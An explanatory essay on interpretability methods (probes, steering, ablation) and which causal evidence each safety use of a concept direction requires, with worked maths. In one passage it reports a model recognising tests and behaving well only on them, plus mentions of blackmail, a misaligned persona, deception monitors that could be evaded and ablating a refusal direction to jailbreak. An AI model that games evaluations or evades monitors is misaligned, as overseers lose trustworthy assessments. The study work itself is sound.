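# Which causal test each safety use of a concept direction requires

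## Concept directions and the three tests applied to them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. The value of this sum for one token at one layer is a vector called an activation. In a typical model, an activation has thousands of entries, few of which individually correspond to something a person could name.

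A concept direction is a unit vector, in the same space, that researchers take to represent a concept such as honesty or refusal. They assume that the further an activation extends along that direction, the more of the concept is present. If that is right, simple arithmetic can measure the concept, add more of it, or remove it. Safety researchers want to use these operations to detect when a model is deceiving its user, make it flatter people less, and erase what it has learned about making pathogens. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on such methods, over 100 of which had come out within a year.

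Each use rests on a different claim about the model, though, and one claim can be true when another is false. For example, activation along a direction may correlate with deception without affecting whether the model deceives.

### Fitting a direction from examples

Fitting a concept direction starts with two sets of text, one with the concept and one without. To get a direction for honesty, *Representation Engineering* (Zou et al., 2023) took true statements, told a chat model to be honest in one condition and dishonest in the other, and stored the activations from both.

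The simplest recipe is the mean difference. Write μ₊ for the average activation over the examples with the concept and μ₋ for the average over those without. The direction is the line from one average to the other, scaled to length one:

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The other common recipe trains a probe, a simple classifier that scores an activation for the presence of a concept. Most probes are linear, and logistic regression is the standard way to fit them. It models the probability that the concept is present as

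p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the activation, w a vector of weights and b a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that p comes out near 1 on the positive examples and near 0 on the negative ones; the penalty on each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the right answer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the many-class version of this formula and pointed out that the problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Divided by its own length, w is a concept direction as well. It is usually not the same one as the mean difference, for geometric reasons that also separate good detectors from good steering directions.

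Zou and colleagues mostly used another variant, in which they paired up activations, subtracted one from the other, and took the axis along which the differences vary most as the concept direction. They report that 5 to 128 examples are typically enough.

However a direction is computed, the person who collected the examples chooses its name. In the honesty data, the two sets of examples also differ in the wording of the instruction, so the fitted vector could just as well represent "was told to lie". Zou and colleagues saw this risk and looked at scenarios where the model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to. The scores still differed visibly between honest and dishonest answers, which is encouraging, although they show this on only a handful of transcripts.

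### Reading, adding, removing

Reading a direction means taking a dot product:

s = w·h

To compute the score, one multiplies the activation and the unit direction vector entry by entry and adds up the results. For a toy activation (2, 1) and the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The direction passes if examples with the concept score higher than examples without it. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A pass is worth reporting if the AUROC is well above 0.5 on examples not used to fit the direction, preferably from a different source, because directions are often used on data that differs from the data they were fitted on (distribution shift). This evidence is correlational, because the test measures whether the score varies with the concept without intervening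 on the model.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs, by adding a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 3, the toy activation becomes (3.8, 3.4) and its score rises to 5. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction. When Zou and colleagues asked a model for a fact about the world, its output was that Mount Everest is the highest mountain. After they subtracted the honesty vector, the output placed the highest mountain in the United States.

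A sufficiency test uses steering to check whether adding the direction produces the behaviour. It should be run on prompts that don't already produce the behaviour. The direction passes if the behaviour appears far more often than with a random vector of the same length and the rest of the output stays normal. A failure is harder to interpret, because the steering may have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer.

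Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

The formula assumes that v is a unit vector; for any other vector, the subtracted term is divided by ‖v‖². Ablation changes the toy activation to (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of 0. A necessity test uses ablation to check whether removing the direction eliminates a behaviour or ability, so it needs prompts where the behaviour is present. The direction passes if the behaviour disappears, unrelated abilities remain, and removing a random direction does not eliminate the behaviour.

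Ablation subtracts however much of the direction is present in each activation, while negative steering, which is sometimes confused with it, subtracts the same amount from every activation. A score of zero does not necessarily mean that the concept is absent. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, remark that nothing is special about an activation of zero and call replacement by the dataset average slightly more principled. For a single direction, this means setting the score to its average, h′ = h − (v·h)v + (v·μ)v, where μ is the mean activation over ordinary text. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a later layer can write the same component back in, so a report that some behaviour survived ablation means little unless the reader knows which layers were ablated.

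The reasons for requiring a random-vector control and normal output predate language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an ideal intervention as "surgical", meaning that it changes the effect only through the supposed cause. One of the entry's counterexamples is a drug trial in which giving the pill triggers a placebo effect, so patients recover even though the drug does nothing. Steering at a very large α can go wrong in a similar way. The refusal rate may drop because the model has stopped writing coherent sentences, and an experimenter who counts only refusals will record a success. Such changes in outputs unrelated to the target concept are side effects.

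### Two gates and a thermometer

Logic gates show why none of these tests can replace another. Let A be the direction under test, B some other part of the computation, and C the behaviour. In an OR gate, C occurs if A or B is on, so each input is sufficient and neither is necessary. In an AND gate, C occurs only if both are on, so each input is necessary and neither is sufficient.

Suppose A and B are each on half the time, independently of one another. A then predicts C with an AUROC of 0.83 (counting ties as half) in both the OR gate and the AND gate. The correlational evidence is the same for both gates, even though the interventions give opposite results.

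The thermometer is the remaining case. It reads high when the room is hot, but warming the bulb does not heat the room, and removing the thermometer does not cool it. Alain and Bengio suggested thinking of probes as thermometers because a probe measures the network without disturbing it. A direction is also like a thermometer when some layer writes it but nothing that produces the behaviour reads it. A thermometer is still a good tool for telling whether the room is hot, which is one reason to doubt that every safety use needs evidence of necessity.

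| Case | How well A predicts C | Turn A on where C is absent | Turn A off where C is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR gate | AUROC 0.83 | C always appears | C persists whenever B is on |
| AND gate | AUROC 0.83 | C appears only if B is on | C always disappears |
| Thermometer | close to perfect | no change | no change |

Real behaviours are matters of degree, and Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define sufficiency and necessity as probabilities. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the effect would have occurred had the cause been present, in cases where both were absent. The probability of necessity is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, in cases where both were present. For A in the OR gate above, sufficiency is 1 and necessity is ½; in the AND gate these values are reversed. Neither probability determines the other,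 but Tian and Pearl show that they are related. The probability that C would occur with A and would not occur without it equals the probability of necessity times the share of cases where A and C are both present, plus the probability of sufficiency times the share where both are absent.

The value of ½ depends entirely on how often B is on. If B were on in every prompt, the necessity of A in the OR gate would drop to 0, even though the gate would be the same. Necessity and sufficiency results therefore describe a direction together with a set of prompts.

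In the OR gate, B is an alternative route, a part of the computation that can carry the concept when the tested direction is gone. Alternative routes are the main reason to be careful with a failed ablation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so an experimenter who removes one rock at a time will conclude that neither broke the bottle. Similarly, language models contain backup heads, components that do little until an experimenter disables the component that normally performs the task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation revealed only the remaining 30%.

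This concern should not be overstated, since Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated perfectly redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model. He also concedes that several causes of one output usually add up, so each one's contribution can still be detected. In either case, the practical advice is to ablate a component when it is active and also to inject it when it is not.

### Pearl's three levels

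The computer scientist Judea Pearl generalized the distinction between reading and intervening. His *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Association, written P(y|x), concerns what seeing x implies about y, as when a doctor infers a disease from a symptom. Intervention, written P(y|do(x)), concerns what happens to y if someone sets x, such as whether my headache will go away if I take aspirin. A counterfactual question concerns a case that has already happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. A question can be answered only with information from its own level or a higher one. A probe's AUROC is an association, the average effect of steering or ablation over a set of prompts is an intervention result, and Tian and Pearl's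 two probabilities are counterfactual. Experiments can't test counterfactuals in patients, because nobody can have the same headache again without the pill, but a neural network can be run on the same prompt twice, with and without the intervention.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate what each level of evidence supports. If a layer's activations predict refusal, then refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, the intervention works under the tested conditions. That doesn't establish that it targets *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks. A successful rerun of one jailbroken prompt establishes only what would have happened on that prompt.

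### How researchers came to separate the tests

Probing came first, and for some years researchers used it without any intervention. In 2015 a few groups in natural language processing trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. In 2016 Alain and Bengio trained probes on every layer of image classifiers. In ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, improving at nearly every step. They also probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, and its random layers reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. This result could have served as a warning that a probe can read information that the network has not been trained to use.

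*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the criticism of probing that began around 2019. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels, which a probe can only memorise. Non-linear probes did well on those too, so part of their accuracy reflected the probe more than the model. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which a property never varied, so it was useless for the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it. Belinkov's main criticism is that a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

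Early intervention experiments disagreed about whether language models use the features that probes find. Giulianelli and colleagues nudged a model's activations in the direction favoured by a probe for grammatical number, and the model got better at subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues projected out the directions found by a series of probes, and saw that high probe accuracy did not reliably mean a large drop in performance when the property was removed. Belinkov presents these as contrary conclusions, but pushing activations along a direction and removing directions are different tests, and an OR gate would produce both results.

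Spurious correlation makes the problem worse. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes representations that lack a concept by construction.

When the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, a probe for it scored about 50%, as it should. As the correlation grew, the probe's accuracy rose even though the concept was still missing, because the probe was using the feature for the main task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws the strict conclusion that probing should only be used to generate hypotheses for causal experiments to confirm.

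By then, Zou and colleagues had turned the complaint into a list of evaluations. Correlation means predicting the concept from activations, on familiar and unfamiliar data. Manipulation means stimulating or suppressing the direction and comparing the effect with a baseline. Termination means removing the direction and measuring what the model loses, as neuroscientists do in lesion studies, and it counts as evidence of necessity. Recovery means removing the concept completely, putting the direction back, and checking whether performance returns. Zou and colleagues use the word sufficiency only for this last test, which is stricter than ordinary steering, where the rest of the model is intact and can contribute to the effect.

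They then compared several fitting methods on one concept, utility (how pleasant or unpleasant a situation is for the person in it), in LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. For correlation, they classified held-out scenarios. For manipulation, they cut off 250 scenarios in the middle, had the model continue each one with the direction added and with it subtracted, and used a sentiment classifier to determine which continuation was more positive. For termination, they projected the direction out and measured the drop in accuracy. Logistic regression classified scenarios most accurately but had little or no effect on the text. A direction from the difference between two prompts did well at both classification and steering, but removing it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. The mean difference did best overall. The comparison covered only one concept in one model, used sentiment as a proxy for utility, and did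 not test recovery. It still shows that a good score on one test does not imply a good score on the next.

Heimersheim and Nanda drew the same distinction for activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. A beginner's example in *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one activation from the Paris run into the Rome run shifts the answer towards Paris, that activation was sufficient in this context. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising when the experimenter copies from a clean run, which shows the behaviour, into a corrupted run, which does not. Denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies in the other direction and shows which are necessary to maintain it. They use the gates to show that the two procedures are not mirror images. Noising finds both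 inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the opposite.

In their invented circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", one component copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron turns the combination into the answer. Noising shows that both words, the copying component and the neuron are necessary. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value already contains the result of everything upstream. The neuron therefore counts as sufficient even though it normally depends on the earlier components. Patching is also coarser than the tests on a direction, because it usually replaces a component's entire output. A successful patch shows that the relevant information passes through that component, but not which direction carries it.

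The pairing has since become standard vocabulary. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, lists noising under necessity and denoising under sufficiency. Researchers vary more in which effects they measure. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, injected and ablated small sets of learned features for relations between words. The relation from a word to a more general one, such as dog to animal, was easy to strengthen and hard to suppress, much as in an OR gate. The relation to a more specific word, such as dog to beagle, responded readily to both interventions. But they measured the effects on a probe's predictions, not on the model's output, and they explicitly claim no effect beyond the probe. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, altered concept components inside models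 that process images and text, and found that the models' answers to questions requiring several steps of reasoning changed.

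## Matching the safety claim to the test

A direction can pass one of the three tests and fail the other two. A researcher who runs all three and only then decides what the direction is good for will nearly always have a success to report. It is safer to choose the test before any experiment, in four steps:

1. Write the claim as a sentence about the model. "This is the sycophancy direction" is only a label. "Subtracting this vector makes the model agree less often with users who are wrong" is a claim.
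2. Name the quantity that would settle it. Here, that is how often the model agrees with false statements after the subtraction, compared with before.
3. Name the inputs for which the claim must hold: single questions in English, say, or long conversations with customers, or anything that anyone might type.
4. Say whether the claim concerns the average over those inputs or the worst of them.

The fourth step, matching the safety claim to the test, is easy to skip but can reverse the verdict. Suppose an intervention cuts some behaviour from 20% of replies to 1%. That is an excellent result if the behaviour is flattery, but it may offer little protection if the behaviour is giving usable instructions for a weapon, because a determined user can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about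 63%. The 1% is also an average over prompts the researcher picked, whereas an attacker picks the prompts that work. No finite sample of prompts can establish the worst case, so evidence for a worst-case claim has to come from serious but failed attempts to break the intervention.

The table applies the four steps to five uses.

| Use | The claim | Quantity that would settle it | Test | Average or worst case |
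|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging a behaviour | Scores are higher when the model deceives than when it does not | Share of deceptive replies caught at a tolerable false-alarm rate, on data like that met in use | Correlation under distribution shift | Average; worst case if someone may try to evade the monitor |
| Inducing a behaviour | Adding the direction makes the model refuse requests that it would otherwise answer | Rise in the refusal rate on those requests | Sufficiency | Usually average |
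| Suppressing a behaviour | With the direction ablated or subtracted, the model rarely flatters | Rate of flattery that remains | Ablation or negative steering, on prompts that may reach the behaviour by different routes | Average for a nuisance, worst case for a danger |
| Removing knowledge or a capability | Nobody can get the model to explain how to make a pathogen | Best result that an adversary can get from the altered model | Necessity, then attempts to recover the ability | Worst case |
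| Explaining why the model acted | The model gave this answer because it took the user for a tester | Whether this answer would have changed without that concept | Necessity and sufficiency on the same prompt, with rival concepts as controls | The single case |

Flagging requires no evidence about what the direction does inside the model, because a direction can detect a concept accurately without affecting the model's output. Explaining an answer requires the most evidence, because another concept that tends to occur alongside the named one could account for the same answer.

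### Why suppression needs more than sufficiency

In the second and third rows, control needs sufficiency only when the goal is to induce a behaviour. If an operator wants more refusals, adding the direction must produce them, but it does not matter whether refusals can also arise in some other way.

Suppressing a behaviour depends on whether anything else can produce it. In the OR gate, A passes the sufficiency test, but that result doesn't show how often B will still produce the behaviour when A is switched off. In the AND gate, switching A off always prevents the behaviour, even though A fails the sufficiency test. A team that discarded every direction that failed that test would therefore lose its best suppressor.

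"Suppression needs necessity" is closer, but still not exact. Suppose the behaviour occurs whenever the contributions of A and B add up to more than 1, and that on some prompt A contributes 1.5 and B contributes 1.2. Ablating A leaves 1.2, so the behaviour persists, which shows that A isn't necessary for it. Subtracting 3 along A's direction leaves −0.3, and the behaviour stops. Negative steering can therefore overpower an alternative route if both routes feed into the same sum. However, it pushes activations to values that the model may never reach by itself, which may cause side effects. Whether a suppression claim holds therefore depends on how much of the behaviour remains under the actual intervention and strength, on prompts chosen to bring out other routes.

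### Estimands and what the evidence leaves open

Joshi and colleagues use terms that make these steps more exact. The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question if one could compute it exactly. For a probe, it is how well one can decode a concept from the activations, and for a steering experiment, it is the change in output from altering the activations. The *intervention class* specifies which alterations count.

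The second item is needed because "without the direction" has no meaning until the researcher says what replaces it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of the sets of model components that carry out particular tasks, lists several options: zero, the average over some reference data, the value from a contrasting prompt, or the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. The study used zero, then repeated its main experiments with averages to see whether the findings held.

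The word "sufficient" can refer to different estimands. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for safety, defines a component's sufficiency as the share of the original behaviour that survives when everything outside the component is set to reference values. For a direction v, this would mean keeping the activation's component along v and replacing the rest with reference values, which is a stricter test than steering. Two teams could therefore correctly report opposite results for the same direction if they define sufficiency differently.

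The third term is the *equivalence class*, the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. You cannot tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, only by using a magnet. Similarly, if two concepts always rise and fall together in the data, you cannot tell from the data which of them a direction represents.

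Different uses can tolerate different amounts of this ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues propose a minimum for three tasks:

| Task | Minimum identification | Ambiguity that does no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | Affine | Any invertible linear mixing of the concepts, plus a shift |
| Steering | Blockwise | Mixing within a group of related concepts, but not between groups |
| Knowledge editing | Elementwise | None between concepts; each coordinate must match one of them, up to its scale |

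The requirements get stricter from classifying to steering to editing a single fact. Suppose s is how positive a text is, p is how polite it is, and a method recovers only the mixtures z₁ = s + p and z₂ = s − p. A linear classifier can still compute s exactly, since s = (z₁ + z₂)/2. However, steering by raising z₁ by 2 with z₂ fixed raises both s and p by 1, so the text becomes more polite as well as more positive. That may be acceptable if the aim is a friendlier tone, but it would not be if z₁ mixed positivity with the topic. Editing one fact without changing related facts requires a coordinate for that fact only.

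The table is a proposal, and the same paper lists as an open question which equivalence classes are enough for reliable steering or editing in practice. The table also grades how cleanly a method separates concepts, which is not what the tests in this report measure. It puts inducing and suppressing a behaviour in the same "steering" row, but they need different evidence, because a perfectly separated coordinate can still be one of two routes to the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of unique recovery concerns the representation and does not establish that the model computes with it.

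### What a drop after ablation shows

Common practice treats ablation as the test of necessity. Barez and colleagues turn this into a score:

necessity = 1 − (average performance under ablation) / (average performance without it)

They recommend comparing the result with the ablation of random components of the same size.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) is a careful example of the practice. The study steered a model at a range of strengths and interpreted the result as evidence of sufficiency. It then removed a direction fitted at layer 40 from all 80 layers, so that later layers could not write it back in. It fitted the direction on 50 items and tested it on another 50, then swapped the halves. It ran each test item with no intervention, with the direction ablated, and with a random direction ablated. Ablating the random direction preserved the behaviour but changed 42 of 50 completions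 in one split and 44 in the other, so the control did affect the model's output.

The results are often less clear-cut than the word "necessary" suggests. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) studied a model that gave misaligned answers to a broad range of questions after training on bad medical advice. Ablating a "persona" direction reduced the rate of misaligned answers from about 21% to about 10%, while a random ablation left it near 22%. The score above is therefore 1 − 10/21, or about 0.52. The paper calls the direction causally necessary but adds that ablation does not eliminate the behaviour, and the remaining 10% is the important number for anyone who wants to suppress it.

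Joshi and colleagues argue that the average effect of ablating a component does not show that the component is necessary. They treat necessity as a counterfactual claim about a specific input, namely that the output on that prompt would have been different without the component. When they audited the wording of 50 papers, they found that calling a component "necessary" because of an ablation result was one of the recurring overstatements.

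The same average drop in a behaviour after ablation can occur whether the direction was necessary in few cases or many. Suppose 50 of 100 prompts produce the behaviour before ablation and 40 do afterwards. If 10 prompts lost the behaviour and none gained it, the direction was necessary in 10 of the 50 cases, or 20%. If 30 lost it and 20 gained it, the direction was necessary in 30 of the 50, or 60%, and the ablation also caused the behaviour in 20 prompts where it had been absent.

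Running the same prompts with and without the ablation solves this part of the problem. *From Behavior to Mechanism* did this with a statistical test that counts only the items whose label changed, and found that they changed in one direction. Huang and Wang went further and scored each example separately. An example passes their necessity test if replacing the concept components disrupts the original answer, and their sufficiency test if restoring them recovers a correct one. They report the share of examples that pass each test and the share that pass both.

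Joshi and colleagues would object that ordinary patching performs only the second of the three steps a true counterfactual requires: inferring the hidden factors that shaped the observed run, changing the component, and recomputing the output with those factors held fixed. This objection seems weak to me when the claim is about a vector, because an experimenter who reruns the prompt with the same weights and the same random numbers for picking tokens has held everything else fixed. The objection is strong when the claim is about a concept ("the model would not have lied had it not represented the user as gullible"), because nobody has worked out which other internal states should change along with that representation and which should stay the same. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in language models.

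A separate problem is that ablating one direction may not remove any of the information (Jiang, 2026, *Refit the Probe*). In the simplest case, an activation stores the same value twice, h = (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy without loss. Performance collapses if the rest of the model uses the first copy and stays the same if it uses the second. The information is still there in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model could do without it.

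Jiang tested this on small sequence models trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. In every case checked, a refitted probe recovered the original probe's accuracy (1.000 both times in one case, 0.987 and then 0.988 in another). Jiang therefore kept fitting probes and removing their directions until no linear probe beat chance or the budget of directions ran out, then deleted the whole subspace spanned by those directions from the running model. As a control, Jiang deleted random subspaces of the same size, because losing many directions damages the model regardless of what they encode.

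Deleting the subspace reversed several conclusions. It removed between 78% and 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with less than 4% for the random control. On the odd-or-even task and one other, ablating a single direction had caused a loss of only 0 to 4.9%, which could be mistaken for proof that the models ignored it. The exception was one training run in which the model still solved the task after deleting 23 directions left a fresh probe at chance. This shows that the model did not need the linearly readable information at that layer.

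The largest model that Jiang swept layer by layer had only 410 million parameters, and in the pretrained models the procedure usually reached its limit on directions before probe accuracy fell to chance. The procedure also removes only information that a linear probe can read. Jiang concludes that ablating a single direction provides no evidence about necessity, which I think is slightly too strong. If ablating a direction destroys a behaviour and ablating comparable random directions does not, then the network in its current state relies on that direction. Jiang calls this fragility and reserves "necessity" for the information. Fragility is useful to a team that wants to suppress a behaviour while the model runs, but it isn't enough for a team that wants to remove knowledge, because someone could retrain the model to use a copy of the information that it currently ignores.

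For most projects, this comes down to a few habits:

- State what replaced the ablated component, and at which layers.
- Run each prompt both ways, fix the random numbers or sample many times, and count the changes in each direction.
- Refit a probe before saying that a concept is gone, which costs very little.
- Report "ablating v lowered the rate from 21% to 10% on these prompts", and keep "necessary" for cases in which the behaviour disappears and a search for other routes has come up empty.

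### How much evidence is enough?

Not everyone accepts that safety work should begin with causal claims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda and colleagues argue that what counts is success on a well-chosen task. Their team previously tried to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now recommends picking a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the real goal, and solving it with the simplest method that works.

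Their best example comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed a misalignment rate of 0% on the company's existing tests because it had become good at recognising tests and behaved well on them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the rate rose to about 8%. This improved the audit even though the researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals.

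The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large number of features. It measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed the activations, but learned little from this. When it tried the features on actual tasks, classifiers built on them mostly did not generalise better to unfamiliar data, contrary to its prediction. The team also doubts that causal interventions give clean answers, because other parts of a model compensate when a component is removed. If so, requiring proof of necessity means relying on a measurement that this compensation distorts.

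The post criticizes experiments that end in a statement about features without testing behaviour, not causal experiments in general. Its own example of a good test is the causal prediction that, if a single direction mediates refusal, ablating it should jailbreak the model.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if the proxy picks out structure that also matters beyond it. Several internal explanations may be compatible with the same success, and some of them will fail on the real target. They read the disappointing classifiers as an example of this, because the training data had not determined which features should carry over. Google DeepMind's post gives an even better example. Several steering vectors completely stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was in a test but did not bring out any blackmail. An auditor who had stopped after trying one of these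 vectors would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model.

Both sides recognize this danger. Nanda and colleagues warn that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep trying to break their own proxies and to try other data. The two sides disagree about whether such efforts are enough.

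The four steps at the start of this section rest on a more moderate view, that the claim determines what evidence is needed. The main attraction of this view is that narrower claims require less evidence. If a team claims only that a score separates deceptive from honest replies in this month's traffic, it can measure that directly, and an ablation would add nothing. If the team also claims to know why the model deceived, it needs more evidence. Joshi and colleagues apply the same rule in their checklist for researchers, which recommends strengthening the method or weakening the claim when the evidence falls short.

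Evidence should be sorted by the safety claim it supports rather than by method. Barez and colleagues recommend necessity and intervention tests for probes, and tests of efficacy, specificity and side effects for steering vectors. These are sensible defaults, but a probe used for monitoring may not need to read a direction that the model's behavior depends on, and a steering vector meant to suppress a behavior needs a search for other ways the model could produce it.

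The third step, naming the inputs, is the weak spot. Correlational evidence is not enough to support the claim "this score will keep tracking deception after the next update," even though the claim is about correlation. Nobody has data from after the next update, and whether the correlation lasts depends on why it holds today, which an AUROC does not show.

The best argument for the most demanding position is that only causal identification lets us predict when a method will fail. Joshi and colleagues point to probes that break under distribution shift, steering vectors that go wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and edited facts that revert when someone rephrases the question. Each had looked fine on the available data. If we know a method's identification conditions, we can check whether the data meet them. For example, if positivity and topic always changed together in the data, the method cannot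 have separated them, so we should expect errors on the first texts where one changes without the other, a problem that more testing on similar data would not have revealed.

So far, though, the position has explained failures better than it has predicted them. Joshi and colleagues leave prospective tests of its predictions to future work, and they describe full counterfactual guarantees as exceptionally difficult to obtain. The conditions are also hard to verify in a model trained on much of the internet. I would therefore not make identification a general requirement. A team that steers a model during one audit and checks the behaviour of that same model can do without it. Identification matters more as the inputs in the claim get further from the inputs tested. That distance is greatest for the work that Google DeepMind's team cares about most, which uses today's models as stand-ins for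 future ones.

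## Why one direction often passes one test and fails another

A mean difference and a logistic-regression probe usually point in different directions, even when computed from the same examples, because the two methods treat the spread of the data differently. Spread matters much more for reading a concept from an activation than for the effect of adding a vector to that activation or removing one from it.

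### Three tests, three formulas

Let Δμ = μ₊ − μ₋ be the mean difference before scaling. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which has one row and one column for each coordinate of the activation. Its diagonal entries are the variances of each coordinate among examples of the same class, and its other entries measure how strongly two coordinates vary together.

A direction w gives each activation the score w·h. The average score differs between the classes by w·Δμ, while the scores within a class have variance wᵀΣw. A good detector has a gap that is large compared with the spread, so the best one maximises

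J(w) = (w·Δμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Setting the derivative to zero gives Σw ∝ Δμ, where ∝ means "equal up to a scale factor". Therefore

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

The discriminant direction is Σ⁻¹ times the difference between the class means, where Σ is the within-class covariance. If the coordinates vary independently within each class, Σ⁻¹ divides each coordinate of the mean difference by that coordinate's variance, so a coordinate that barely varies gets a large weight. If activations vary equally in all directions within each class, the discriminant and the mean difference point the same way. When both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC, and logistic regression finds the same direction given enough data.

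Steering instead depends on the weights of the later layers. Suppose these weights determine a vector u, and the behaviour depends on the activation h only through u·h. Adding αv to h then changes u·h by α(u·v). The covariance does not appear in this formula. The vector u does not appear in J, and activations and labels alone cannot determine it, however many examples there are.

Ablating a unit vector v leaves a class gap of

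u·Δμ − (v·Δμ)(u·v)

in the quantity that the later layers read. If v points along Δμ, the gap is zero for every u. For any other v, it depends on u.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem before language-model researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) is about the practice of training classifiers on brain recordings and then treating the weights as a map of the brain. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs the most accurate reading of a mental state, which the weights provide. But a surgeon who used the same weights to find where that state arises could cut the wrong tissue.

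In their simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a distractor such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and a second channel records only the distractor, x₂ = d. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal, since x₁ − x₂ = s. Both channels get equally large weights, although the second contains no signal.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights (1, −1) a filter. A filter extracts a signal from the data, partly by cancelling whatever gets in the way. The corresponding pattern is (1, 0), which shows how much each channel changes when the signal changes. They prove that one can convert a filter w for a single signal into its pattern a:

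a ∝ Σₓw

Here Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes pooled. If π is the share of positive examples, then Σₓ = Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, and applying the conversion to the discriminant gives

Σₓ(Σ⁻¹Δμ) = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

The bracket is a number, so the pattern of the discriminant is the mean difference, up to scale. The discriminant is the best filter for reading the concept from the activations, and the mean difference is the change in the activations that goes with the concept.

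This suggests steering with the pattern. In the two-channel example, adding the filter (1, −1) raises s by 2 but also lowers d by 1, whereas adding the pattern (1, 0) raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged. If d were the topic of a text, steering with the filter would also change the topic. But a pattern is only correlational evidence, so the model may not use the signal where it appears.

### A worked example

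Suppose activations have two coordinates and are normally distributed within each class, with Δμ = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(1, 0.04). The class means differ equally in both coordinates, but the second coordinate is much less noisy. The model's later layers use only the first coordinate, so u = (1, 0).

The discriminant is (1/1, 1/0.04) = (1, 25). For normal distributions with equal covariance, AUROC = Φ(d/√2). Here d is the gap between the two classes' average scores divided by the standard deviation within each class, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The discriminant has d = √26 ≈ 5.10 and an AUROC of 0.9998, while the mean difference has d = 2/√1.04 ≈ 1.96 and an AUROC of 0.917.

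We can compare the discriminant and the mean difference as steering vectors by scaling both to length one, which makes the discriminant (0.04, 0.999) and the mean difference (0.71, 0.71). Adding the discriminant moves the coordinate that the model uses about 18 times less than adding the mean difference does, because the discriminant lies almost entirely along the coordinate that the model doesn't use.

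| Direction | AUROC | Shift in the used coordinate per unit of steering | Class gap left in the used coordinate after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant, (1, 25) | 0.9998 | 0.04 | 96% |
| Mean difference, (1, 1) | 0.917 | 0.71 | 0% |

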